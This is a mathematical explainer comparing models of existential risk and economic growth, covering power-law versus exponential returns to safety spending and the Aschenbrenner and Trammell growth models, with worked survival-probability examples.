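Since H^(−β) equals exp(−β·ln H), a power law is exponential decay in the logarithm of spending. When a budget grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so under the power law it reduces hazard only as much as a linearly growing budget does under exponential decay.

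The table compares the laws for different paths of spending and danger. The constants h, m, k, d and g_H are all positive.

| Safety spending | Danger factor | Exponential decay: X is finite | Power-law decay: X is finite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Never | Never |
| h·ln(1 + t) | Constant | If ah > 1 | Never |
| h·t^m | Constant | Always | If βm > 1 |
| h·t^m | t^k | Always | If βm > k + 1 |
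| h·t^m | exp(dt) | If m > 1, or if m = 1 and ah > d | Never |
| exp(g_H·t) | t^k | Always | Always |
| exp(g_H·t) | exp(dt) | Always | If βg_H > d |

Take the borderline case from the growth-rate condition, with consumption growing at 1.5% and safety spending at 2%. Under the power law the hazard stays at 0.1% a year and long-run survival is impossible. Now replace H^(−0.3) with exp(−a(H − 1)) and set a to 0.3, so that a 1% rise in today's budget lowers today's hazard by 0.3% under either law. The hazard becomes

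δ(t) = 0.001·exp(0.006t − 0.3·(exp(0.02t) − 1)).

At first this hazard is flat too. After 50 years it has fallen to 0.081% a year, after 100 years to 0.027%, and after 200 years to about one in three billion. Substituting u = exp(0.02t) turns the integral into

X = 0.05·exp(0.3) · ∫₁^∞ u^(−0.7)·exp(−0.3u) du,

which comes to 0.079. The long-run survival probability is about 92%, with the same spending, the same danger and the same initial effect that gave zero under the power law.

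For a long time it would be hard to tell which law applied. The chance of surviving the first century is 93% under exponential decay and 90% under the power law. The chance of surviving a thousand years is 92% under exponential decay but 37% under the power law.

The effect of the budget on the hazard shows the same pattern:

| Safety spending, relative to today | Hazard left under exponential decay | Hazard left under the power law |
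|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 74% | 81% |
| 10 times | 7% | 50% |
| 100 times | About one part in 8 trillion | 25% |

A single estimate of what spending achieves is also not enough to tell whether risk falls exponentially or as a power law. Jones's baseline assumption, that spending one year's GDP halves the removable risk, fits both his exponential curve and the curve 1/(1 + x), where x is spending in years of GDP. For large budgets, the second curve behaves like a power law with β = 1. After two years' GDP has been spent, a quarter of the removable risk remains on Jones's curve and a third on the second curve. After ten years' GDP, less than a thousandth remains on Jones's curve and an eleventh on the second.

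### Where a power law might come from

Hazard should decay exponentially with safety spending when the money buys independent layers of protection at a constant price. If each layer stops half of whatever gets past the others, then spending the price of one more layer always halves the remaining hazard.

Hazard follows a power law if the layers become steadily more expensive. Suppose each new layer still halves the hazard but raises the total bill tenfold. The number of layers then grows with the logarithm of spending, and β is ln 2/ln 10, or about 0.30, which happens to be Aschenbrenner's illustrative value. Choosing between the two laws therefore partly means guessing whether cheap safety measures will run out.

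Research costs may rise in this way. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt recalls his earlier argument that the expected benefits of working on problems of unknown difficulty should often grow roughly as the logarithm of the resources invested. Intuitively, if nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort required, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of being the one that solves the problem.

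If safety knowledge grows logarithmically with spending, and each unit of knowledge removes the same fraction of the remaining hazard, the hazard falls as a power law in spending. The constant fraction is an assumption that Cotton-Barratt's argument doesn't include. If each doubling of spending instead removed the same absolute amount of hazard, the hazard would reach zero at a finite budget rather than follow a power law.

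The data can also show a power law when spending is not what lowers the hazard. In the scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a laboratory that devotes all of its computing power to safety gains enough knowledge to halve the hazard at any given capability level every 2.9 months, while computing power doubles every six months. Plotted against computing power, the hazard would halve with every 40% increase, which is a power law with an exponent of about 2.1.

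But in this model, as Gan points out in the companion paper on allocating computing power, learning depends on the share of computing power devoted to safety, not the amount. If computing power doubled every three months instead, knowledge would accumulate no faster, and the observer would measure an exponent of about 1. Treating the original 2.1 as a true safety exponent would therefore lead to the mistaken prediction that faster growth in computing power brings faster protection.

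### How consumption turns into danger

The threshold of 2% a year also depends on the assumption that danger is a power of consumption, so that it grows exponentially whenever consumption does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025; revised April 2026) restates Aschenbrenner's formula but uses two milder ones in its calculations for an economy run by AI, where the side effects of growth gradually endanger humanity.

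In one of these formulas the hazard is ε·ln C, so exponential growth in consumption raises it only linearly over time. Here ε is the increase in the hazard per unit of log consumption, not a percentage response. If consumption starts at C = 1 and grows at rate g, the hazard at time t is εgt and the probability of surviving to t is exp(−εgt²/2). Extinction is therefore certain eventually, and Growiec and Prettner calculate an expected lifespan of √(π/(2εg)). With ε at 0.001, that is 177 years if consumption grows at 5% a year and 72 years if it grows at 30%.

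Neither of the milder formulas includes safety spending. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI whose goals became fixed before anyone noticed the danger, and which therefore does nothing about it. They describe this as H = 0, which would make the hazard infinite in Aschenbrenner's formula. Their version for this case therefore drops the spending term, which has the same effect as holding H constant at its starting level.

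Adding the spending term to the logarithmic formula goes beyond their paper, but it changes the outcome completely. If the hazard is ε·ln C·H^(−β), then with exponential growth in both consumption and spending it equals εgt·exp(−βg_H·t), and its integral is

X = εg/(βg_H)².

This is finite for any positive β and any positive growth in spending, however slow. The danger grows linearly, and protection grows exponentially.

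To compare this with the earlier example, let the danger factor be 1 + 0.4·ln C instead of C^0.4. At today's consumption, the two forms have the same value and respond equally to a small increase in consumption. If consumption grows at 1.5% a year, danger grows 1.6-fold in a century under the logarithmic form and 1.8-fold under the power form. After 500 years, it has grown 4-fold under the logarithmic form and 20-fold under the power form.

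With a starting hazard of 0.1% a year and a β of 0.3, spending growth of 2% now gives a long-run survival probability of 72%, compared with zero under the power form. Growth of 1.5%, which keeps spending in a fixed proportion to consumption, gives 60%. At lower growth rates the probability stays above zero but falls quickly, to 37% with 1% growth and 4% with 0.5%.

In Growiec and Prettner's other formula, the hazard rises toward a ceiling as consumption grows. Without safety spending, the hazard becomes almost constant, so extinction is again certain. If safety spending H is added in the same way as before, any exponential growth in H makes the total hazard X finite. For example, with a ceiling of 0.1% a year, β of 0.3 and spending growth of 2% a year, X stays below 0.17 however fast consumption grows.

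A budget that grows only as t^m can also keep cumulative hazard finite against these milder dangers. If consumption grows exponentially, βm must exceed 2 for the logarithmic danger and 1 for the danger with a ceiling. No such budget is enough against Aschenbrenner's form of danger.

### Dangers with different exponents

The model uses a single pair of exponents, ε and β, for all existential risk. The post on extending Aschenbrenner's model considers giving sectors such as AI and synthetic biology their own ε and β. Because hazards add, X is then the sum of the sectors' totals, and every sector has to meet the growth-rate condition separately.

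Suppose two dangers each start at 0.05% a year. Consumption grows at 1.5%, spending against each danger grows at 3%, and β is 0.3 for both. The danger exponent is 0.4 for the first and 0.7 for the second. The hazard from the first falls by 0.3% a year and adds 0.17 to X over all time. The hazard from the second grows by 0.15% a year, so its total is infinite and long-run survival is impossible.

As the hazard from the better-controlled danger fades, the other danger makes up a growing share of the total, and the exponent of the combined hazard rises from the average of the two danger exponents, 0.55, towards 0.7. An analyst who used the average throughout would find that βg_H still exceeded εg_C and wrongly calculate a 26% chance of long-run survival.

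Moving money between the dangers could restore a chance of survival, because spending on the second danger must grow by more than 3.5% a year, but spending on the first only by more than 2%. If the budget for the second grew at 4% and the budget for the first at 2.5%, the cumulative hazard from each would be 0.33, and the long-run survival probability would be 51%. The second budget would eventually make up most of the spending, so total safety spending would have to grow at nearly 4% a year. In the long run, the growth rate of the whole safety budget depends on the danger that is hardest to control.

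## Aschenbrenner's growth model: can safety spending grow fast enough?

The growth-rate condition takes the growth of consumption and safety spending as given. If the danger exponent ε exceeds the safety exponent β, safety spending has to outgrow consumption forever, but the condition doesn't determine whether an economy can do that. In his 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner puts the power law inside a standard model of economic growth, in which people and ideas limit how fast anything can grow.

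### People, ideas and two sectors

One sector of the economy makes consumption goods, and the other makes safety goods, which range from pollution control to laboratories that keep engineered pathogens from escaping. Each sector employs workers to produce its goods and scientists to find better ways to produce them.

Let A be the stock of ideas for consumption and B the stock of ideas for safety. Total output in the two sectors is

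C = A^α · (consumption workers), H = B^α · (safety workers),

and the stocks of ideas grow according to

dA/dt = (consumption scientists)^λ · A^φ, dB/dt = (safety scientists)^λ · B^φ.

Here H is the output of safety goods, which takes the place of safety spending in the hazard formula. The parameter α measures how much ideas add to output. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of scientists less than doubles the rate of discovery. φ is always below 1, which means that each further 1% of ideas takes more research than the last. (Neither α nor φ has the meaning it had in Jones's risk curve.)

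Population grows at a constant rate n. With a fixed share of people in research, the growth rate of A is proportional to (population)^λ/A^(1−φ), and it can stay constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast. Ideas therefore grow at λn/(1−φ) in the long run, and output per person grows at α times that rate:

g = Rn, where R = αλ/(1−φ).

R, the long-run return to research, is the growth in output per person that each percentage point of population growth sustains. If the population grows at rate n, output per person grows at g = Rn and total output at g + n = (1 + R)n. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, n is 1%, α is 1, λ is 0.3 and φ is 5/6, so R is 1.8. Output per person can then grow at 1.8% a year and total output at 2.8%.

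### A fixed safety share

The rule-of-thumb allocation fixes the share of workers and scientists in safety. Under this allocation, the hazard changes at the rate (ε − β)(g + n), so it rises 0.28% a year when ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3.

Aschenbrenner calls ε − β the scale effect because it gives the change in the hazard when the whole economy grows and nothing else changes. He points out that earlier economic work on catastrophes implicitly sets the scale effect to zero by assuming that averting each catastrophe costs a fixed fraction of consumption.

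When β exceeds ε, long-run survival is possible even if the planner puts a low value on life relative to consumption. Such a planner would let the safety share shrink towards zero, but safety output would still grow and the hazard would still fall exponentially. With ε at 0.3, β at 0.4 and utility curvature γ at 1, the hazard would fall by 0.13% a year. If it started at 0.1% a year, the chance of long-run survival would be 47%, compared with 70% under the fixed share.

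### How far safety can outgrow consumption

When ε exceeds β, keeping a fixed share of workers in safety gives no chance of long-run survival, so workers have to keep moving into safety. This raises the growth of safety output only temporarily, because the share cannot exceed one. In the long run, safety output grows at (1 + R)n, as it would with a fixed share, so it can keep growing faster than consumption only if consumption growth slows.

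Consumption can keep growing while a shrinking share of people work to produce it, if the population grows fast enough. With the simulation's parameters, the planner eventually reduces the share of people working in the consumption sector by 0.47% a year, halving it about every 150 years, but the number of these workers still rises by 0.53% a year. They also keep finding new ideas, so consumption per person grows at 0.49% a year and total consumption at 1.49%, compared with 2.8% for safety. At these rates, growth in safety lowers the hazard by 0.84% a year, while growth in consumption raises it by 0.60%.

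There is a limit to how far this can go. For consumption per person not to fall, total consumption has to grow at least as fast as population, at rate n. Safety output can therefore grow at most 1 + R times as fast as consumption, while the growth-rate condition requires it to grow more than ε/β times as fast. Both are possible only if

ε/β < 1 + R, or equivalently (ε − β)/β < R,

which is Aschenbrenner's condition. With his exponents the left side of the second version is 1/3. For R he cites a range of 0.5 to 2, from work by the economists Charles Jones and Paul Romer, so the exponents pass at both ends. At the low end they pass narrowly. With R at 0.5 and population growing at 1%, consumption per person has to grow by less than 0.125% a year forever. With R at 2, it can grow by almost 1.25%.

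### How highly people value survival

Even if a safe path exists, the planner in the model may not choose it. The planner maximises the expected lifetime utility of a representative person, who discounts the future at a rate ρ and gets utility ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) from consumption c. The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death. The planner does not care about the distant future for its own sake.

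Let V be the value of the representative person's future life, measured in years of current consumption. Raising consumption by 1% raises the hazard by ε percent, so the extra danger costs ε·δ·V for each unit of extra consumption. Once ε·δ·V reaches 1, consuming more does as much harm as good. When ε exceeds β, growth pushes the planner towards this limit, and in the long run

δ ≈ 1/(εV).

The hazard then falls exactly as fast as V rises. How fast V rises depends on γ.

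If γ is above 1, the utility of extra consumption falls quickly as people grow richer, and V grows in proportion to c^(γ−1). Consumption per person, c, grows exponentially, so the hazard falls exponentially at γ − 1 times the growth rate of c, and the cumulative hazard X is finite.

If γ is exactly 1, V grows only as the logarithm of consumption, and so in proportion to time. The hazard then falls as 1/t, the borderline case in which X is infinite. With the simulation's other parameters, the hazard approaches 4.5/t, so each doubling of elapsed time cuts the probability of survival to about 4% of what it was.

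If γ is below 1, V levels off and the hazard settles at a positive constant. With γ at 0.9 and the other parameters unchanged, the formula in Aschenbrenner's draft puts that constant at about 0.4% a year. But the derivation reverses two signs. By the draft's first-order condition, the value of life is current utility divided by (ρ + the hazard − the growth rate of that value), and the draft instead subtracts the hazard and adds the growth rate. Correcting the signs raises the constant to about 0.6% a year. The probability of long-run survival is zero either way, and the results for γ of 1 or more do not change, because the hazard and the growth rate both vanish in the long run.

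Most of the estimates of γ that he reviews, which come from asset prices and labour supply, are above 1. The table shows what the planner does for different values of R when γ is 1.5, population growth is 1%, and ε and β are the same as before. The last column assumes that the hazard is 0.1% today and immediately starts falling at its long-run rate.

| R | Growth of safety output | Limit on growth of consumption per person | Growth the planner chooses | Fall in the hazard, per year | Long-run survival |
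|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.125% | 0.06% | 0.03% | 3% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.22% | 0.11% | 41% |
| 1.8 | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.49% | 0.24% | 66% |
| 2 | 3% | 1.25% | 0.56% | 0.28% | 70% |

A higher γ makes the hazard fall faster, but only up to a limit. With R at 1.8, the hazard falls by 0.09% a year if γ is 1.1 and by 0.39% if γ is 4. It cannot fall by more than 0.44% a year in the long run, because at that rate consumption per person has stopped growing.

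Greater patience, meaning a lower discount rate ρ, reduces the hazard but does not change how fast it eventually falls. In the long run V is inversely proportional to ρ, so halving ρ halves the hazard at any given level of consumption. Aschenbrenner calculates that with γ at 1.5, doubling everyone's consumption would raise concern for safety about as much as lowering ρ from 2% to 1.41%. But with γ at 1, X is infinite at any positive discount rate, however small.

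### From today to the long run

These are long-run results, and Aschenbrenner simulates the path to them with γ set to 1.5. He chooses the other parameters so that, in the model's present day, a year of life is worth about four times annual consumption, consumption per person grows about 1% a year, about 95% of workers make consumption goods, and the hazard is about 0.1% a year.

In the simulation, the hazard keeps rising for some time because people are not yet rich enough to give up much consumption for safety. As they grow richer, workers move into safety first and scientists follow much later. The hazard then begins to fall, eventually exponentially. The probability of long-run survival, counted from today, is 19.3%.

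That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.65. If the hazard had started falling today at its eventual rate of 0.24% a year, the cumulative hazard would have been 0.41. So about three quarters of it comes from the delay before the hazard reaches that rate of decline, which the long-run condition does not include.

Faster growth shortens the delay, so if population grows at 2% rather than 1% for 30 years, the probability of survival rises to 20.8%, even though the hazard is higher at first. But 40 years of 2% population growth followed by 40 years of none lowers the probability by 0.17 percentage points, because the temporary boom adds danger without leaving people any richer afterwards.

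The hazard takes many centuries to rise and fall, and someone looking at just a few hundred years around the present would probably see only rising risk. This makes it hard to check the predicted decline against history.

### When no allocation works

If ε/β is greater than 1 + R, the hazard grows even when nearly everyone works on safety. Writing consumption growth as population growth plus growth per person, g_c, the hazard then changes at the rate

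(ε − β)n + εg_c − βRn.

The first term is the scale effect of a growing population, and the last is the effect of better safety technology. If β is 0.3 and R is 1.8 as before, but ε is 0.9, and consumption per person is flat, population growth of 1% raises the hazard by 0.60% a year. Safety research lowers it by 0.54% a year, so the hazard grows by 0.06% a year. Starting from a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 25%, and the long-run chance of survival is zero.

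Aschenbrenner considers two solutions and rejects both. The first is for people to accept falling consumption. In this example, a decline of just over 0.067% a year would make the hazard start falling, and consumption per person would take about a thousand years to halve. But consumption would have to keep falling forever, and the model assumes that at some level of poverty life becomes worse than death.

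The other way out is to stop population growth. He argues that safety technology would then stop improving too, leaving the hazard stuck at a high level. His own equations do not quite imply this. With a constant number of scientists, the growth rate of ideas tends to zero, but ideas go on accumulating as a power of time. Solving dB/dt = (scientists)^λ·B^φ with a fixed number of scientists gives

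B = B₀·(1 + t/τ)^(1/(1−φ)),

where τ depends on how fast ideas are growing at the start. If consumption and the number of safety workers also stay constant, the hazard falls as (1 + t/τ)^(−αβ/(1−φ)). This is the polynomial case, so X is finite if αβ/(1 − φ) is above 1.

With the simulation's α and φ and a β of 0.3, that exponent is 1.8. If population growth stops when the hazard is 0.1% a year and safety ideas are growing at 1.8% a year, then τ is 333 years, X is 0.42, and the probability of long-run survival is 66%. Continued population growth would have made that probability zero. If ε were 0.4 rather than 0.9, consumption per person could keep rising as any power of time below t², and X would still be finite.

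This way out is not always available. The same R of 1.8 could come from a λ of 1 and a φ of 0.44, which would make the exponent 0.54, too low for survival. While population is growing, only R matters. Once population stops growing, the source of the diminishing returns behind R matters too. They do less damage if they come from scientists getting in each other's way than if they come from ideas getting harder to find.

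Trammell worked out a variant with a fixed population and productivity that is assumed to grow exponentially. In that variant, survival is possible even when ε is much larger than β, provided γ is not too small, although the result was provisional while he and others checked the 2019 draft for errors. Because the population is fixed, total consumption can grow as slowly as the planner likes while safety output keeps its full growth rate. If ε were ten times β and productivity grew at 1.8% a year, consumption growth below 0.18% a year would be slow enough.

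The abstract of the 2019 draft ends with a warning that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert. The abstract of Aschenbrenner's 2020 working paper omits that sentence but otherwise describes the same rise and fall in risk. In the 2024 rewrite, Trammell and Aschenbrenner replace population-driven research with technology that grows at a constant rate.

### The evidence on the exponents

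Whether survival is possible in the 2019 model depends on ε, β and R. Aschenbrenner has direct estimates only for R, and those are for the economy as a whole. He assumes that safety research has the same returns as other research, for lack of evidence either way. He also cites work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that returns to research are diminishing sharply in many industries, which suggests that R is towards the low end of the range.

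Aschenbrenner infers the relative size of ε and β from history. Output has grown many times over in the past century, and the danger of a man-made catastrophe seems to have grown too. Efforts to reduce that danger, such as nuclear disarmament and AI safety research, barely existed before then, so the share of output that goes to safety has probably risen. If the hazard grew even though safety grew at least as fast as consumption, ε must be larger than β.

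The inference is valid if the power law holds with constant exponents, but he admits he found no good data on safety spending. It also supports a stronger conclusion than the one he draws. Suppose consumption grew at 3% a year over the century and safety spending at 6%. A rising hazard would then require ε to be more than twice β, which rules out survival in the growing-population model if R is 1 or less. If safety spending grew even faster from its tiny base, the implied ratio of ε to β would be higher still.

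I am inclined to read this as a reason to doubt the power law at very low spending.

Under a literal power law, the hazard is highest when safety spending is near zero. But 150 years ago, spending was near zero and the man-made hazard was negligible. Growth rates measured from such a low base may be of little use for estimating how the hazard responds to spending now.

Aschenbrenner takes the hopeless case seriously. With R = 0.5, it would occur if ε = 0.75 and β is below 0.5, or if ε = 0.5 and β is below 1/3. His example for the top of the range, R = 2, ε = 1.5 and β = 0.5, falls exactly on the boundary. There, consumption per person levels off and the hazard stays constant, so the probability of long-run survival is still zero.

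He then sets the hopeless case aside, partly because he thinks the middle case is more likely and partly because nothing anyone did would matter if catastrophe were certain. The second reason helps decide which case to plan for, but it isn't evidence about which case is true.

### Changing the hazard formula

Better data on the past would settle the matter only if the exponents stayed the same. Suppose ε is 0.9, β is 0.3 and R is 1.8, so that long-run survival looks impossible. After 200 years, however, safety technology matures, and each further 1% of safety output lowers the hazard by 0.5% instead of 0.3%. If consumption per person stays flat and safety output grows at its long-run rate throughout, the hazard rises from 0.1% to 0.11% a year over the first 200 years and then falls by 0.5% a year. The probability of long-run survival is then about 65%, although even perfect measurements of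 the exponents at the start would have implied zero.

The formula treats all consumption as equally dangerous, so society could also lower ε by deliberately choosing safer kinds of consumption. But if the cheap safety measures run out and β drops, a path that meets the condition today could fail it later.

The hopeless case also depends on the assumption that danger comes from total consumption. Aschenbrenner defends this assumption by noting that climate change depends on total emissions and nuclear winter on the total number of weapons. If the hazard depended on consumption and safety output per person instead, population growth would no longer add to it directly. Holding consumption per person flat would then let the hazard fall at the rate βRn, which is positive for any exponents.

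In *Summary*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, Harris (2023) relays the objection that new technology, rather than consumption, plausibly drives the most worrying risks. A pathogen design, for example, can be dangerous before anyone produces anything with it. Moving scientists out of the consumption sector would help with this kind of danger, but moving workers out would not. If the danger depended only on consumption technology, A, society could stop adding to it by giving up consumption research, while safety output kept growing. The hopeless case would then disappear again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft and believe that their newer model withstands it.

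Finally, the favourable results assume that a single planner allocates the whole world's labour. Protection against existential risk benefits every country whether or not it pays, so Aschenbrenner thinks the real allocation is unlikely to be optimal. Rival states may also build dangerous technology for fear of falling behind, even if they are rich. If countries kept about 5% of their workers working on safety, as in the simulation's present day, and never moved more scientists into it, long-run survival would be impossible even though a safe path was available.

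## Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model: a planner who buys more safety as income rises

The 2024 rewrite of *Existential Risk and Growth* replaces the two sectors and the growing population of the 2019 draft with a single level of technology, A, which grows at a constant rate g whatever anyone does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how much potential income a planner would give up for safety as society grows richer, and whether that would keep the cumulative hazard finite.

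### Technology, consumption and hazard

A is the most that people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety. The planner lets them consume a share x of it, so consumption is C = A·x. The remainder, A·(1 − x), is safety spending. It covers services such as pandemic detection, and also the income that society forgoes when it bans risky ways of producing things. The hazard is

δ = δ̄·A^ε·x^b,

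where δ̄ is a constant. (The paper writes α for ε and β for b.) The danger exponent ε now applies to technology, so 1% more technology raises the hazard by ε percent if x stays the same. Cutting x by 1% lowers the hazard by b percent. In the simulation ε is 1 and b is 2. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard, and halving the consumed share cuts it to a quarter.

The model requires b to be above 1, which means that each further sacrifice of consumption achieves less than the one before. To support this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-aimed spending over a decade would cut the chance of catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. Cutting the risk by at least 5% for about 0.06% of world consumption implies a b of at least 87. But the estimate concerns the first and cheapest measures. Long-run survival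 depends on what happens when x is close to zero, and nobody has evidence about that.

The model also requires b to exceed ε. Substituting x = C/A into the hazard formula shows why:

δ = δ̄·C^b·A^(−(b−ε)).

If consumption stays fixed and all growth goes into safety, the hazard falls at the rate (b − ε)g, which is 2% a year in the simulation. If b equals ε, the hazard doesn't depend on technology, so it stays constant at any given level of consumption. If b is smaller than ε, the hazard rises even if consumption stays fixed. In the last two cases, catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilization.

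This is close to the power law of the 2019 draft. As x approaches zero, safety spending A·(1 − x) approaches A, so in the long run the hazard is proportional to C^b·H^(−(b−ε)). With the simulation's values, consumption has an exponent of 2 and safety spending an exponent of 1, so the growth-rate condition requires safety spending to grow more than twice as fast as consumption. Population growth no longer forces total consumption up, so the planner can always arrange this, though she may not want to.

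### The planner's balance

The planner discounts the future at a rate ρ and values consumption C at (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or ln C when the utility curvature γ is 1. Death has a value of zero. The variable v is the expected value, in the same units, of everything that follows if civilization has survived so far.

Suppose that she considers letting people consume 1% more this year. Their utility rises by 1% of C·C^(−γ), or C^(1−γ). The hazard rises by b percent, which costs 1% of b·δ·v. If she is already giving up some consumption for safety, she adjusts x until the gain and the cost are equal:

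C^(1−γ) = b·δ·v.

In a poor society, the left side is larger even when people consume everything, so the planner keeps the consumed share at 1 and the hazard rises at the rate εg. When γ is above 1, growth in consumption lowers the left side, while δ and v on the right both rise. The two sides eventually become equal, and from then on the planner restricts consumption to keep them equal.

Rearranging gives the hazard after that date as δ = C^(1−γ)/(b·v). With γ above 1, utility can never exceed 1/(γ − 1), however rich people become, so v levels off at 1/(ρ(γ − 1)). In the long run the hazard therefore falls at γ − 1 times the growth rate of consumption, g_C. By the hazard formula it also changes at the rate b·g_C − (b − ε)g. Setting the two equal,

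−(γ − 1)g_C = b·g_C − (b − ε)g, so g_C = (b − ε)g/(b + γ − 1),

and the hazard falls at the rate

(b − ε)(γ − 1)g/(b + γ − 1).

With γ at 1.5 and g at 2%, consumption grows by 0.8% a year, the consumed share falls by 1.2% a year, and the hazard falls by 0.4% a year. Because the hazard falls exponentially, X is finite.

### The simulated path

The simulation sets ρ to 2% and starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard starts at 0.024% a year and reaches about 0.1% by the present day, 75 years later. It peaks at about 0.18% roughly 25 years from now, when the planner makes her first sacrifice, and returns to today's level about 130 years from now.

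Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the probability of long-run survival from today at about 65%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.43. The next 25 years, when the hazard is still rising, add only about 0.035 of this. Nearly all the rest comes from the decline that follows, because the hazard eventually takes more than 170 years to halve.

In the model, the planner sacrifices so much for safety that 325 years from now people consume only about 2.5% of what they could, though that is about 17 times what they consume today. The planner is still far from minimising risk. If society froze consumption at today's level and put all further growth into safety, the hazard would immediately start falling by 2% a year, and the chance of long-run survival would be about 95%.

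In this version the hazard rises only while society spends nothing on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that this is unappealing, since safety efforts and danger have arguably both grown over the past century. In an appendix, they fix this by making the first sacrifices of consumption extremely effective. The planner then gives up a little consumption from the beginning, and the hazard rises and then falls smoothly. The long-run rates of decline stay the same because they depend only on how the hazard behaves when x is small.

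### Why γ has to be above 1

The planner's balance also shows what happens at lower values of γ. The table keeps the simulation's other parameters.

| γ | Growth of consumption | Hazard in the long run | Long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% a year | Settles at 0.5% a year | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1% a year | Settles at 0.1% a year | 0 |
| 1 | 1% a year | Falls as 1/t | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.95% a year | Falls by 0.1% a year | Above 0 |
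| 1.5 | 0.8% a year | Falls by 0.4% a year | Above 0 |
| 2 | 0.67% a year | Falls by 0.67% a year | Above 0 |
| 4 | 0.4% a year | Falls by 1.2% a year | Above 0 |

When γ is exactly 1, the balance reduces to δ = 1/(b·v), and v grows in proportion to time, as in the 2019 model. The hazard approaches

δ ≈ ρ/((b − ε)g·t),

which is 1/t with the simulation's parameters. Each doubling of elapsed time then halves the probability of survival. A planner with half the discount rate would achieve 0.5/t, and each doubling would leave 71% of the previous probability, but the limit is still zero. The planner is behaving optimally by her own lights throughout. She spends a growing share of income on safety, the hazard approaches zero, and catastrophe is still certain.

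When γ is below 1, utility has no upper limit, and v grows as fast as C^(1−γ). The planner has ever more to lose, but ever more to gain from consuming too, and the hazard settles at a constant,

δ → (1 − γ)(ρ − g_v)/(b + γ − 1), where g_v = (b − ε)(1 − γ)g/b

is the growth rate of v. In this case technological growth can shorten civilization's expected life. At γ = 0.9, an economy stuck at its 1949 technology would face a hazard of 0.024% a year and last about 4,200 years on average. A growing one would end up with a hazard of 0.1%, which leaves an expected 1,000 years or so.

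### Exponential protection in the same model

The constant exponent b makes this a power-law model. An appendix works out an alternative based on redundant safeguards. Each unit of consumption carries some risk, society surrounds it with H/C units of protection, and a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail independently. The hazard is then proportional to

C·exp(−a·H/C).

The hazard here decays exponentially with the ratio of safety spending to consumption, rather than with the amount spent. A society that kept this ratio constant would gain no safety from growth. But the ratio has no upper limit, because consumption can become an arbitrarily small share of potential output. The hazard therefore doesn't have the floor that arises when protection depends on the share of output spent on safety.

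With γ above 1, the hazard now falls at (γ − 1)g, or 1% a year at the simulation's values instead of 0.4%. The planner also gives up much less consumption. In the power-law version the consumed share halves every 58 years. Here it falls only as 1/t, so consumption eventually grows at almost the full 2% a year.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner solve this version only for γ above 1, but the same balance can be worked out for lower values. Under redundancy, a 1% rise in the consumed share raises the hazard by 1 + a/x percent. This percentage replaces b and grows roughly in proportion to time. At γ = 1, the hazard falls as ρ/(gt)² instead of 1/t, so X is finite. Below 1, the hazard falls as a multiple of 1/t instead of settling at a constant, but X is still infinite. At γ = 0.9, the multiple is 0.09, so each doubling of elapsed time lowers the probability of survival by about 6%.

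### If technology grows more slowly

Exponential growth over an infinite future is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that technology eventually grows only as t^k, so its yearly growth rate, k/t, keeps falling.

In the long run the hazard is proportional to A raised to the power −(b − ε)(γ − 1)/(b + γ − 1). In the simulation that power is −0.2, so k has to be above 5. In general, X is finite only if

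k > (b + γ − 1)/((b − ε)(γ − 1)).

The December 2024 version of the paper misprints b − ε here as ε − b. That would make the threshold −5, so any growth would be enough. The formula for exponential growth has the correct order, and the condition above follows from it.

The threshold falls sharply as γ rises, from 21 at γ = 1.1 to 3 at γ = 2 and 1.7 at γ = 4. At γ = 1.5, redundant safeguards lower it from 5 to 2.

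Suppose the hazard has already entered its long-run decline and stands at 0.1% a year, with technology growing at 2% a year. If growth stays at 2%, the cumulative hazard X is 0.25 and the chance of long-run survival is 78%. If growth starts at 2% but then slows, the chance is 61% when technology follows a t^10 path, 22% on a t^6 path, and zero on a t^5 path. The hazard initially falls by 0.4% a year in all four cases, so observers would have trouble telling them apart for a long time.

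The paper also extends the result to a much wider class of hazard functions. When γ is above 1, survival is possible if consumption under the planner's policy eventually outgrows t^(1/(γ−1)) by some fixed power of t, however small. Survival is impossible if consumption grows more slowly than t^(1/(γ−1)) and the percentage response of the hazard to x stays bounded. At γ = 1.5 the boundary is t², which matches the technology threshold because consumption grows as t² when technology grows as t^5.

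### Permanent stagnation

If technology stops advancing for good, the planner faces the same choice every year and makes the same decision. The hazard is then constant, so X is infinite. In the simulation, if growth stopped today, the probability of survival would halve about every 690 years. If growth stopped 325 years from now, when society is much richer and safer, it would halve about every 1,500 years. A stagnant society could make X finite only by consuming less and less forever.

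Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the next century's nuclear standoffs again. If such shocks kept recurring, the world would presumably suffer a catastrophe eventually.

In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner contrast their model with earlier work on growth and existential risk, in which stagnation is perfectly safe. They conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, this rate can be finite if developing new technology is dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

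2PM takes all this as a case against slowing down in general, but the mathematical case against a temporary pause is much weaker. Holding technology at today's level for ten years would add about 0.01 to X and lower the chance of long-run survival from 65% to a little over 64%. The paper calculates that a sudden leap ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Both figures assume that all technology stops or speeds up together. A pause that held back dangerous technologies while protective ones kept improving could lower the risk.

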